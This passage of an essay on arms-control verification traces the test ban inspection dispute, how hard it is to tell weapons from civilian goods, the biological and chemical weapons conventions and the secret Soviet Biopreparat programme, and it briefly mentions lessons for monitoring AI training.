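The same dispute had shaped the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The superpowers could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for monitoring AI training, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year in early 1963 and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about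 how to carry out the inspections. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests.

Soviet officials said that mandatory inspections would amount to espionage. Coe and Vaynman cite a secret American paper from the same year that took this fear seriously, because inspectors travelling through Soviet territory might find targets for an American attack. The treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, as Coe and Vaynman's model implies.

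It is still hard to believe that the difference between three and seven inspections a year was all that kept the two governments from a complete ban. Seven could hardly have been disastrous if three were safe. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and opponents of a ban could always insist on less uncertainty. They warned, for instance, that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but no one knew how practical it would be.

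A negotiation can fail over inspections when the underlying reason is military value, as the Baruch Plan formula implied. Both superpowers wanted to keep developing warheads, and both carried out most of their nuclear tests underground after 1963. One explanation of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, based on low military value, is that they gave up atmospheric testing because they could do most of what they needed underground.

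Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic arguments over verification are disagreements about how tempting cheating is and how likely a government is to catch it. They argue that if inspections posed no security risk, both governments could adopt whatever level satisfied their most suspicious officials. This assumes that some level would satisfy those officials. In the appendix to their article, they also mention that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. Some failures that negotiators attributed to inspections may therefore have had other causes.

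### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Most military technologies also have civilian uses, but some are much easier to monitor than others. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to cyber weapons, and classified each in two ways.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but the same fermenter can produce vaccines or germs for a weapon. A rival has to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

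Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and greater integration makes the transparency–security trade-off worse. Nuclear plants have few uses and usually stand apart from other facilities, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's army. Drones have many military and commercial uses, so an inspector in a drone factory might learn about weapons and products that the agreement does not cover.

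The table shows what this implies for agreement, with an example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles | Warships: possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: very unlikely |

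The failed anti-satellite talks of 1978–79 belong in the last category. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The United States refused because it considered the shuttle civilian. Inspectors might have resolved such questions, but both militaries were coming to depend on satellites for intelligence and navigation, and neither wanted the other to inspect its satellites.

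One weakness of this classification is that integration is hard to separate from military value, since an army usually cannot easily give up a technology it uses for many tasks. States may have failed to limit drones because inspections would expose too much, because drones are too useful, or both. Long-range nuclear missiles are a more informative case because they were central to war plans but had few uses and were separate from other forces. The superpowers limited them, as one would expect if monitoring matters more than military value, although the early limits were loose.

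### A ban that nobody could check

The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) even though they thought a ban on biological weapons was impossible to verify by ordinary means. This is difficult to explain if monitoring alone decides whether states reach an agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe classify biotechnology after 1953 as highly integrated into the civilian economy, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Under their theory, this should make agreement nearly impossible. They count the BWC as moderate support because it had no verification and the Soviet Union broke it. This seems generous, since governments did reach an agreement. The classification is also doubtful for 1972, because by their own account civilian uses expanded greatly only after scientists learned to modify living organisms in 1973. If biotechnology still had few civilian uses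 when governments signed the BWC, the theory would imply a narrow agreement with intrusive inspections, but the BWC is broad and has no inspections.

They also give the simpler low-value argument: Washington saw little military benefit in biological weapons and therefore expected Moscow to have little reason to cheat. In the worked example, if W − V is below about 2.1, trying to build the weapon costs more than the expected gain, so the right side of the condition is negative and the deal holds even if the watcher has no chance of detecting anything. Coe and Vaynman leave such weapons out of their analysis because no state would build them, so no deal would be needed. The United States was close to this position in 1969, when it gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty, because it thought their low value made monitoring unnecessary.

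Secrecy did affect the form of the treaty. The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union would have found them too intrusive. The United States became reluctant later. In 1991, when it already knew about the Soviet violations, it opposed routine inspections, mainly to protect its research on defences against biological attack, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite. Biotechnology companies also resisted inspections, to protect valuable discoveries.

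The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this largely to the state of the chemical industry, which was older and already heavily regulated, and had fewer secrets that would help a competitor. American officials in 1969 had considered chemical weapons more useful than biological ones, so someone judging by military value alone would not have expected chemical weapons to get the stronger treaty. However, governments signed the convention after the Cold War, when they may have valued chemical weapons less.

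The case for signing the BWC without inspections depended on Washington being right about how much Moscow valued the weapons and on Moscow having little to gain by keeping them secret. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon will reveal it so that it can use its strength in bargaining. A government that wanted biological weapons only for use in a war would have no such reason to reveal them, and its rival might never learn that it had built them. Vaynman and Volpe think the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions better.

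## The case that judgements of military value can be changed

The United States could sign the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) without inspections because its officials had decided that biological weapons were of little use. Some scholars think such decisions result partly from argument, moral stigma and bureaucratic politics. They accept that governments give up a weapon more easily when they think it has little value, but they deny that this value is a fixed fact that governments discover. If they are right, campaigners and officials can help lower a weapon's value, and in twenty years rivals may be able to limit a weapon that is central today.

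Chemical weapons are the best test of whether judgements of military value can be changed. American negotiators left them out of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, partly because many governments found them useful. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty that bans them and provides for inspections to verify compliance.

### How gas became unacceptable

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, explains the taboo on chemical weapons by tracing how people argued about gas over the twentieth century. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald 1996) begins with a somewhat accidental ban. The Hague Conference of 1899 prohibited shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Armies used gas anyway in the First World War, but later diplomats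 could claim to be reaffirming an old rule, which was much easier than creating a new one.

After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments, especially in the United States and Britain, exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and save their budgets. The campaign backfired because it frightened people into wanting a ban. A committee of experts unanimously advised the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid only its use against cities and other concentrations of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, instead proposed forbidding any first use of gas, and the delegates agreed. The treaty never came into force because France objected to its rules on submarines, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

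After that, officers who wanted gas had to answer an objection that nobody raised against artillery. Armies never fully adopted gas and entered the Second World War poorly prepared to use it. The longer it went unused, the more abnormal it seemed. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, summarising Price, describes a tentative limit that became a firm one.

The arguments of people who opposed or broke the ban on gas changed too. In the 1920s Senator David Reed told the US Senate that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. In the 1980s Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then claimed self-defence and said it supported the ban.

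The delegates of 1899 and 1921 agreed to ban gas because they expected to give up little, since the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical warfare. They had not concluded that gas was useless. Low military value is an even weaker explanation for why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific war. American tests showed that gas would work well against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation that would have held the United States back.

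Kenyon (2000), in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, gives a less moral explanation for the restraint in using gas across the Second World War as a whole, which is mainly fear of retaliation against civilians without masks. He adds that gas did not suit fast-moving armoured warfare and took up transport that armies wanted for high explosive. Price and Tannenwald don't dispute that these factors mattered, but argue that if gas had carried no stigma, armies would have overcome the practical obstacles, as they do with most new weapons.

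### Eisenhower and the "tabu"

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. It defines the taboo as the shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, which is distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The taboo can restrain leaders who do not hold this belief, because allies and voters would punish them for breaking it. Leaders who do hold it stop considering the nuclear option at all. In both cases, the burden of proof moves to those who want to use the weapon. Governments then pay for conventional weapons that can do the same jobs, which leaves nuclear weapons with fewer uses.

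The clearest episode comes from the Korean War, in the spring of 1953, when President Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using atomic weapons seven times. Eisenhower thought them cheaper than conventional bombing and saw good targets for them. On 31 March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" around atomic weapons would have to go. Dulles admitted that, given world opinion, the United States could not use them for now. They were speaking in secret, so this was not a bluff aimed at Moscow, and Soviet retaliation seems to have worried them less than public opinion did. Both men thought the weapons useful and believed that a moral judgement they did not share was stopping them.

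This restraint had limits. In May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China that would have broken the taboos on both chemical and atomic weapons. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions and then strike them with atomic weapons. A truce in July made the Eisenhower government's plan unnecessary. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to atomic weapons and gained time, which seems fair.

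She also noticed that officers who favoured using the bomb in Korea tended to find many suitable targets, while those who opposed it found few. Moral reluctance may have lowered the opponents' estimates of the bomb's usefulness, but it is equally possible that they opposed using it because they saw few targets.

Both theories concern the use of weapons, but most arms control deals with possession. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, just as the taboo was forming. A government can consider first use of a weapon unthinkable and still want thousands of them as a deterrent. A stigma can produce a treaty like the BWC only if it extends to owning the weapon. Among the weapons that both superpowers held in large quantities, this has happened only with chemical weapons.

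### Meselson's argument about cheap weapons

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, tried to change officials' minds by appealing to American interests. He spent the summer of 1963 at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory. By his later account, an officer there told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded instead that, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most other countries could not, it would be foolish to pioneer a cheap means of mass killing that those countries could copy.

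Meselson helped organise a petition against chemical and biological weapons that thousands of scientists sent to President Johnson in 1967. During the review of 1969 he put his case to Congress and to Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. Others made the same argument, including Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, who told a scientific symposium in October 1969 that the spread of these weapons would reduce American power. Wright (1990), who quotes Swyter in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, thinks this consideration may have been decisive for Nixon.

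Strictly, this argument is about the danger of other countries' weapons rather than what America's own could do. In the Baruch Plan formula, it raises B, the gain from a mutual limit. A stigma instead lowers V, the loss if a rival cheats, because the rival would also hesitate to use any weapons it had hidden.

Meselson's influence is hard to judge. The secret papers of 1969 mention the spread of cheap weapons, but they also discuss delay and unreliability at length, and the programme was already small. He and his allies probably did more to get the weapons reviewed than to determine the outcome of the review.

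His later campaign against nerve gas is more revealing. In Meselson (1975), *Non-Nuclear Arms Control*, he again warned that American interest in a cheap weapon would encourage smaller countries, and perhaps paramilitary groups, to acquire it. He pointed out that after the first surprise, modern masks and suits protect soldiers well. The Pentagon answered that this protection was why it needed gas, since the threat of a reply in kind would burden Soviet troops with masks and suits too. Meselson replied that such a threat would do nothing about the casualties and confusion of a surprise attack, and might even tempt Moscow to believe it could break a deadlock with gas without provoking a nuclear response.

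The United States had renounced biological weapons but kept its nerve gas. The same person made much the same case to the government about both, and won completely only where the armed forces had little use for the weapon, as one would expect from the low-value argument. Persuasion still had some effect on chemical weapons, since the United States made none between 1969 and December 1987.

### From the failed ban to the inspections offer

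The U.S. Department of State's account of the BWC gives the American reasons for leaving chemical weapons out of the treaty. Many states kept these weapons to deter a chemical attack or respond to one, and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Military usefulness is therefore only part of the explanation, since the weapons were too useful to ban without inspections.

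Both superpowers had large stocks of chemical agents. According to Kenyon, the Soviet Union declared about 40,000 tonnes at the end of the Cold War and the United States about 29,000. The Soviet figure was far below what most American analysts had estimated in 1969, so either the analysts were badly wrong or much of the stock was gone by the time the Soviet Union declared it.

In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a ban on chemical weapons, adapted from the text of the BWC. Western governments wanted on-site inspections, which the Soviet bloc rejected completely. American and Soviet diplomats held their own talks from 1976 to 1980. They agreed on several parts of the eventual treaty, including declarations of stocks and a ten-year period for destroying them. They also agreed that either side could request an inspection, which the other could refuse.

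Meanwhile the Pentagon wanted to replace its ageing stocks with binary weapons. A binary shell carries two less toxic chemicals, kept apart until they mix on the way to the target. Meselson put the cost at about a billion dollars, plus perhaps three-quarters of a billion to dispose of the old stock. The new shells would be no more effective in battle, but their supporters hoped that safer weapons would overcome public opposition to moving nerve gas and storing it near the front. The Defense Department argued for them in Congress, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued against them, and the House of Representatives refused the money in 1974. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon valued chemical weapons enough to pursue them even though their unpopularity made this politically difficult.

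Iraq's use of mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, which the United Nations confirmed in March 1984, made the talks more urgent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Vice President Bush presented an American draft treaty with short-notice inspections that April, and Moscow dismissed it at once.

Moscow reversed itself three years later, in August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections on request, with no right of refusal. One American negotiator recalled, in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, that when his Soviet counterpart first said he was ready for surprise inspections, he thought the man was joking. Until that year the Soviet Union had not admitted having chemical weapons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*. In October the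 Soviet Union showed foreign experts its secret site at Shikhany, and in November Soviet scientists visited an American depot in Utah.

In December, the United States began producing binary weapons. In June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop all production and cut their stocks by about 80 percent, with each country's inspectors monitoring the other's cuts. HISTORY.com's *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production of chemical weapons* (2010) describes the agreement as partly an attempt to discourage smaller countries from acquiring chemical weapons. It never formally came into force, but the wider talks in Geneva produced a global treaty two years later.

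### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Members must destroy their stocks and the plants that made them. The draft treaty gave them ten years to do so, the Los Angeles Times reported in *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992). SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) stresses that the convention banned "a proven weapon", unlike the advance bans on weapons in Antarctica or on the seabed.

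Like the BWC, the convention bans substances according to their purpose, because industry needs many toxic chemicals. It also has lists, quantities and an inspectorate in The Hague, which the BWC lacks. Its three lists, or schedules, set controls based on how much civilian industry uses each chemical.

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
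| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Moderate, as in inks and dyes | Declarations above set amounts, inspections of larger plants |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large, as in plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, possible inspections above 200 |

A member may also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that governments found it particularly hard to agree on the scope of these inspections. They worried that inspectors would see intelligence equipment or advanced weapons. Under the final rules, a host government cannot refuse an inspection, but it may cover equipment and restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security but does not remove it. No member requested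 a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Russia reported in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stocks of chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023. Britain has accused Russia of keeping a secret nerve agent programme and of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018.

### What changed between 1971 and 1993

Protective equipment probably reduced the value of gas to both superpowers, but it cannot explain the timing. Soldiers already had good masks and suits in 1975, and the United States still kept its stocks.

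The Iran–Iraq War fits the dates better. Gas worked for Iraq partly because Iran could give modern protection to only a small share of its front-line troops. Gas was therefore worth more to poorer countries fighting one another than to two well-equipped alliances. In 1975 Meselson had written that no country without nuclear weapons was thought to hold nerve gas. By the end of the century, Kenyon cited claims that as many as twenty states outside the East–West confrontation had taken a serious interest in chemical weapons. In January 1989 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, showed Shevardnadze evidence that Libya was building a chemical weapons plant. Shultz found him "as concerned as we are", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise to Investigate U.S. Stand on Libyan Plant, Shultz Says*. Meselson's argument about cheap weapons had not changed since the 1960s, but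 officials could now see evidence for it.

The end of the Cold War rivalry did most to change military doctrine. The United States had kept chemical weapons mainly to answer a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, and by 1990 such an attack was very unlikely. That December, Tannenwald reports, President Bush decided that he would not retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas against American troops. In May 1991 he announced that the United States would give up the right to retaliate with gas once the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Retaliation had been the purpose of keeping the weapons since 1969, so the United States gave up much less by signing the convention in 1993 than it would have by accepting a ban in 1971.

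The Soviet offer on inspections is harder to explain this way. It came in 1987, before the rivalry ended. In December of that year, the Federation of American Scientists noted that NATO still counted chemical weapons as a Soviet advantage. If NATO was right, Moscow was offering to trade away something useful. A new leadership that was less afraid of foreign inspectors explains the offer better, which favours the view that monitoring had been the obstacle.

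Stigma alone cannot explain the change either, because it was already strong in 1971, although it later grew. Photographs from Iraq's 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja did much, in Kenyon's judgement, to build public support for an effective ban. Stigma may be why governments chose a permanent worldwide ban rather than letting their old stocks run down.

### Does stigma stick only to poor weapons?

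Realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by power and interest, would object that moralists can attach a lasting stigma to a weapon only after armies have found it inadequate. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review mainly about biological weapons, suggests that deterrence, technical limits and the weapons' own problems may explain why states have not used them on a mass scale.

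Price and Tannenwald reply that armies often rated gas highly, and that people assume it was useless because it was not used. They concede that they did not study weapons for which no taboo developed. Submarines used against merchant ships are an obvious candidate. The treaty that Hughes negotiated banned gas and also forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without warning, a practice that had caused outrage in the First World War. In the Second World War, the major powers mostly refrained from using gas on one another, but Germany soon abandoned the limits on submarines, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. Submarines were devastating against shipping, and nothing else was as effective. This comparison favours the realists, but one comparison cannot settle the matter, especially as fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas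 more than it restrained submarine attacks.

The order of events can help decide between the two views. If realists are right, military enthusiasm for a weapon should fade before the stigma against it takes hold. This largely happened with biological weapons, which American officials were giving a low priority before public protests peaked. The 1899 rule against gas, however, came before the weapon existed.

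Tannenwald proposes a test based on secret records. If only material factors matter, officials deciding whether to use a weapon should talk about targets, stocks, costs and escalation. If a taboo matters as well, some should say that using the weapon is simply wrong, or complain that other people think so. The records from 1953 contain such statements about nuclear use. A comparable test for agreements would need records of officials who thought a weapon valuable but agreed to ban it because they could no longer defend owning it. The American record on chemical weapons does not clearly provide such evidence, because by 1991 the military case for them had weakened too.

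Stigma may not prevent the use of a weapon that becomes useful again. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But international investigators later found that the Syrian government kept using chemical weapons after joining. The stigma gave the government a reason to hide what it was doing, but did not make it stop.

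## The Biopreparat programme and what Moscow thought biological weapons were worth

Like Syria later, the Soviet Union joined a ban on a weapon and secretly kept it. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972 and ratified it in March 1975, while building the largest known biological weapons programme in history. Whether the BWC still supports the low-value argument depends on how valuable Soviet leaders thought these weapons were, and when they came to that view.

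### How outsiders know about it

The fullest account is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history of almost 900 pages. They interviewed scientists who had worked in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the programme, and read weapons scientists' memoirs and the work of Russian investigative reporters. Their witnesses included both defectors and people who had stayed in Russia. They also had Communist Party Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

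There is much less evidence about why Soviet leaders wanted the programme. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the documents from the time of the decision are still secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top, and they heard most of what they know about the Defence Ministry's plans from military colleagues. In an earlier article, Zilinskas said that the military part of the programme was larger and more important than Biopreparat and remained unknown to outsiders.

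### A failing programme finds a sponsor

By the late 1960s, the Soviet programme was about forty years old and doing badly. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in Biopreparat, claimed it was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Zilinskas gives two probable reasons. Most top Defence Ministry officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons far surpassed biological ones, which is close to what Kissinger's staff concluded in 1969. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, until 1964.

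Two men did most to revive the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and then one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run the biological weapons programme for the General Staff since the 1950s. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly urged the Central Committee to apply the new molecular biology to weapons, in a memorandum modelled on one a physicist sent Stalin about nuclear weapons in 1938. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected and who knew of the memorandum's contents only from friends in the Academy.

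The sources differ on when Moscow created Biopreparat. According to Zilinskas, a top secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In his testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) says that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the very end of 1971. In an earlier paper, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, Leitenberg (1996) dated the directive that set up Biopreparat to 1973. Most likely, the leadership made the decision in 1971 and set up the organisation over the next two years.

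| Date | Treaty | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | Stagnating |
| 1970 or early 1971 | Geneva talks deadlocked | Ovchinnikov's memorandum |
| March 1971 | Moscow accepts a separate biological treaty | Decision pending or recent |
| End of 1971 | American and Soviet drafts already agreed | Central Committee approves expansion |
| April 1972 | Signature | Expansion under way |
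| 1973 | – | Biopreparat at work under its first head |
| March 1975 | Entry into force | Construction continues |

### Civilian on paper

Biopreparat was officially part of the Soviet microbiological industry, and its plants made a wide range of civilian products, but it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff. Smirnov headed this directorate, which took over the biological weapons programme from his previous one in the early 1970s.

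Leitenberg used Russian press accounts from 1992 and 1993 to describe how this worked. Biopreparat's first head was a general, V. I. Ogarkov. Its central staff of about 150 were officers on loan who had worked at the Defence Ministry's own biological facilities. The ministry gave Biopreparat its technical documentation and then acted as its customer. Some of Biopreparat's enterprises had nothing to do with weapons and allegedly served as cover. Others kept idle production lines for use if a major war seemed near.

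The Defence Ministry kept its own laboratories, which were older and more secret. In 1987 Moscow declared five of them to other BWC members as defensive sites. The ministries of agriculture and health also took part. In his testimony, Leitenberg put the whole programme at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar count: five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

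Staff estimates vary much more, mainly because they count different things. The first four figures in the table are from Leitenberg's 1996 paper, and the last is from a review of his book with Zilinskas.

| Who is counted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All Biopreparat employees in the 1980s, including those on civilian work | 25,000 |
| Workers at 20 facilities, according to US military intelligence in 1994 | 6,500–25,000 |
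| Staff of the 12 facilities that Russia declared in 1993 | At least 6,000 |
| Scientists engaged in the research in 1992, according to a Russian general | 400 |
| Everyone employed between 1928 and 1992 | Up to 65,000 |

Biopreparat's budget in the 1980s was about 100 million roubles a year. Outsiders do not know what share of the money or staff went to banned work. American estimates varied so widely that Leitenberg thought the analysts probably knew little about what each site did. He still judged the Soviet research programme to be at least ten times the size of the American one at its late-1960s peak.

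### Scientists with something to sell

Ovchinnikov probably cared little about biological weapons. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he saw them as a way to gain political power and direct money to the researchers he favoured. Soviet biology needed expensive new laboratories, and the military had the best claim on the budget. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential in winning approval. A second, public edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

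Smirnov had a more direct interest, because he had to defend his directorate against colleagues who thought it useless. Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened their case. Smirnov could answer them by pointing to a new science. Brezhnev's Politburo left most military questions to the Defence Ministry, so once Brezhnev was known to favour biotechnology, few officials would have challenged the details. Zilinskas also suggests that a secret weapons programme helped Brezhnev reassure critics of his warmer relations with Washington.

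This complicates the argument that scientists can change a government's view of a weapon. Meselson had tried to persuade Washington that biological weapons were not worth having, and at almost the same time Ovchinnikov was persuading Moscow that they soon would be. American publications also helped Soviet supporters of biological weapons. Some scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought that two works by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme, had done the most to convince Soviet leaders to expand their own programme in the 1950s. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a speculative article about future biological weapons. In Moscow such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed that the American one did too.

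### The belief that Washington was cheating

All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been told in KGB briefings that the United States was still working on offensive biological weapons. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that his tour was superficial.

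American intelligence had helped encourage these suspicions. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the historian and former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general spying for the Americans, was among those who passed Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a secret programme after Nixon's renunciation. Leitenberg adds that the FBI and the US Army had been running a wider deception about American chemical and biological research since 1965. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the messages about a continuing programme until early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year. The Central Committee approved the expansion a few months later.

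The dates fit, but it is hard to tell how much the deception mattered. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that in his view it had not affected the decision to violate the BWC. The two statements are compatible if the false reports influenced which agents the programme worked on but not the decision to have a programme. Leitenberg relied partly on interviews with former officials and partly on the deception's absence from the Central Committee papers. Those papers begin in 1986, so they are weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971.

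Soviet concern about the American programme also predated Nixon's decision. Garthoff found an index reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match what it described as an extensive and successful American effort. The United States did have an offensive programme at the time.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had given up its biological weapons, though they may not have told anyone. Even if Soviet leaders sincerely believed that Washington was cheating, this could not have been their whole motive for cheating. They must also have thought the weapons mattered. American officials had decided they could tolerate a secret Soviet programme because it would do the United States so little harm, and Soviet leaders could have tolerated an American programme for the same reason if they had shared that view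 of the weapons.

### War plans that no outsider has seen

Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked every former Soviet weapons scientist they interviewed how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. None had the clearance to know, but many thought the weapons were meant for China, whose huge population they believed the Soviet Union could not counter with nuclear weapons alone. Others' remarks suggested a war with NATO. Zilinskas reasons that the weapons might have been intended for use after a nuclear exchange, to hinder American recovery.

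His suggestion about the United States fits poorly with Leitenberg's account of delivery. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, and the aircraft it planned to use could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He infers that the targets must have been in China, or in Europe and its surroundings.

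The military records and testimony available to historians contain almost nothing on how Moscow valued biological weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about strategy and published the results in two volumes. According to Zilinskas, the word "biological" does not appear in either. About nine-tenths of the material concerns nuclear weapons, and the rest concerns chemical and conventional ones. Secrecy is one explanation, since the biological programme was more highly classified than the nuclear one and perhaps only a dozen officers on the General Staff knew about it. The US Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in a declassified report, some time after 1979, that the Soviets were still evaluating the weapons' military utility, which would mean that Moscow had spent years building the programme without deciding what it was for.

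Biological weapons were probably not central for Moscow, although they were worth more to it than to Washington. Soviet war plans are unlikely to have depended on a weapon that most of the planners had never heard of. A small group of officers and officials valued biological weapons as a reserve capability or a possible technological surprise. The rest of the government either deferred to that group or did not know about the weapons.

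### Defectors and denials

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk gave Western governments their clearest early sign of the programme. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the US government's 1984 compliance report, which accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive programme. Moscow denied it, and at a conference of BWC members in 1986 the Soviet ambassador said that his country had no biological weapons and was not developing any. That November, according to Leitenberg, Soviet leaders began discussing whether to destroy their stocks of biological weapons and keep the rest of the programme.

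In late October 1989, Pasechnik defected to Britain and described Biopreparat to British intelligence. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Soviet papers that show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed giving the Americans some information about Sverdlovsk and related questions. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

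The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter with a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to Gorbachev, whose earlier role he considers unclear. Leitenberg is certain, based on the Politburo papers, that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal and offensive. On 1 August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told James Baker, the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons." British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

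Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, finally acknowledged the programme in January 1992, when he referred to "a lag in implementing" the convention. In April he issued a decree banning work that breached it. According to The Spectator (1993), Russian diplomats later told the United Nations that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave Western officials a second account from a senior insider. After further defections, the British and American governments concluded that the programme was continuing.

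### The inspections that stopped at the barracks gate

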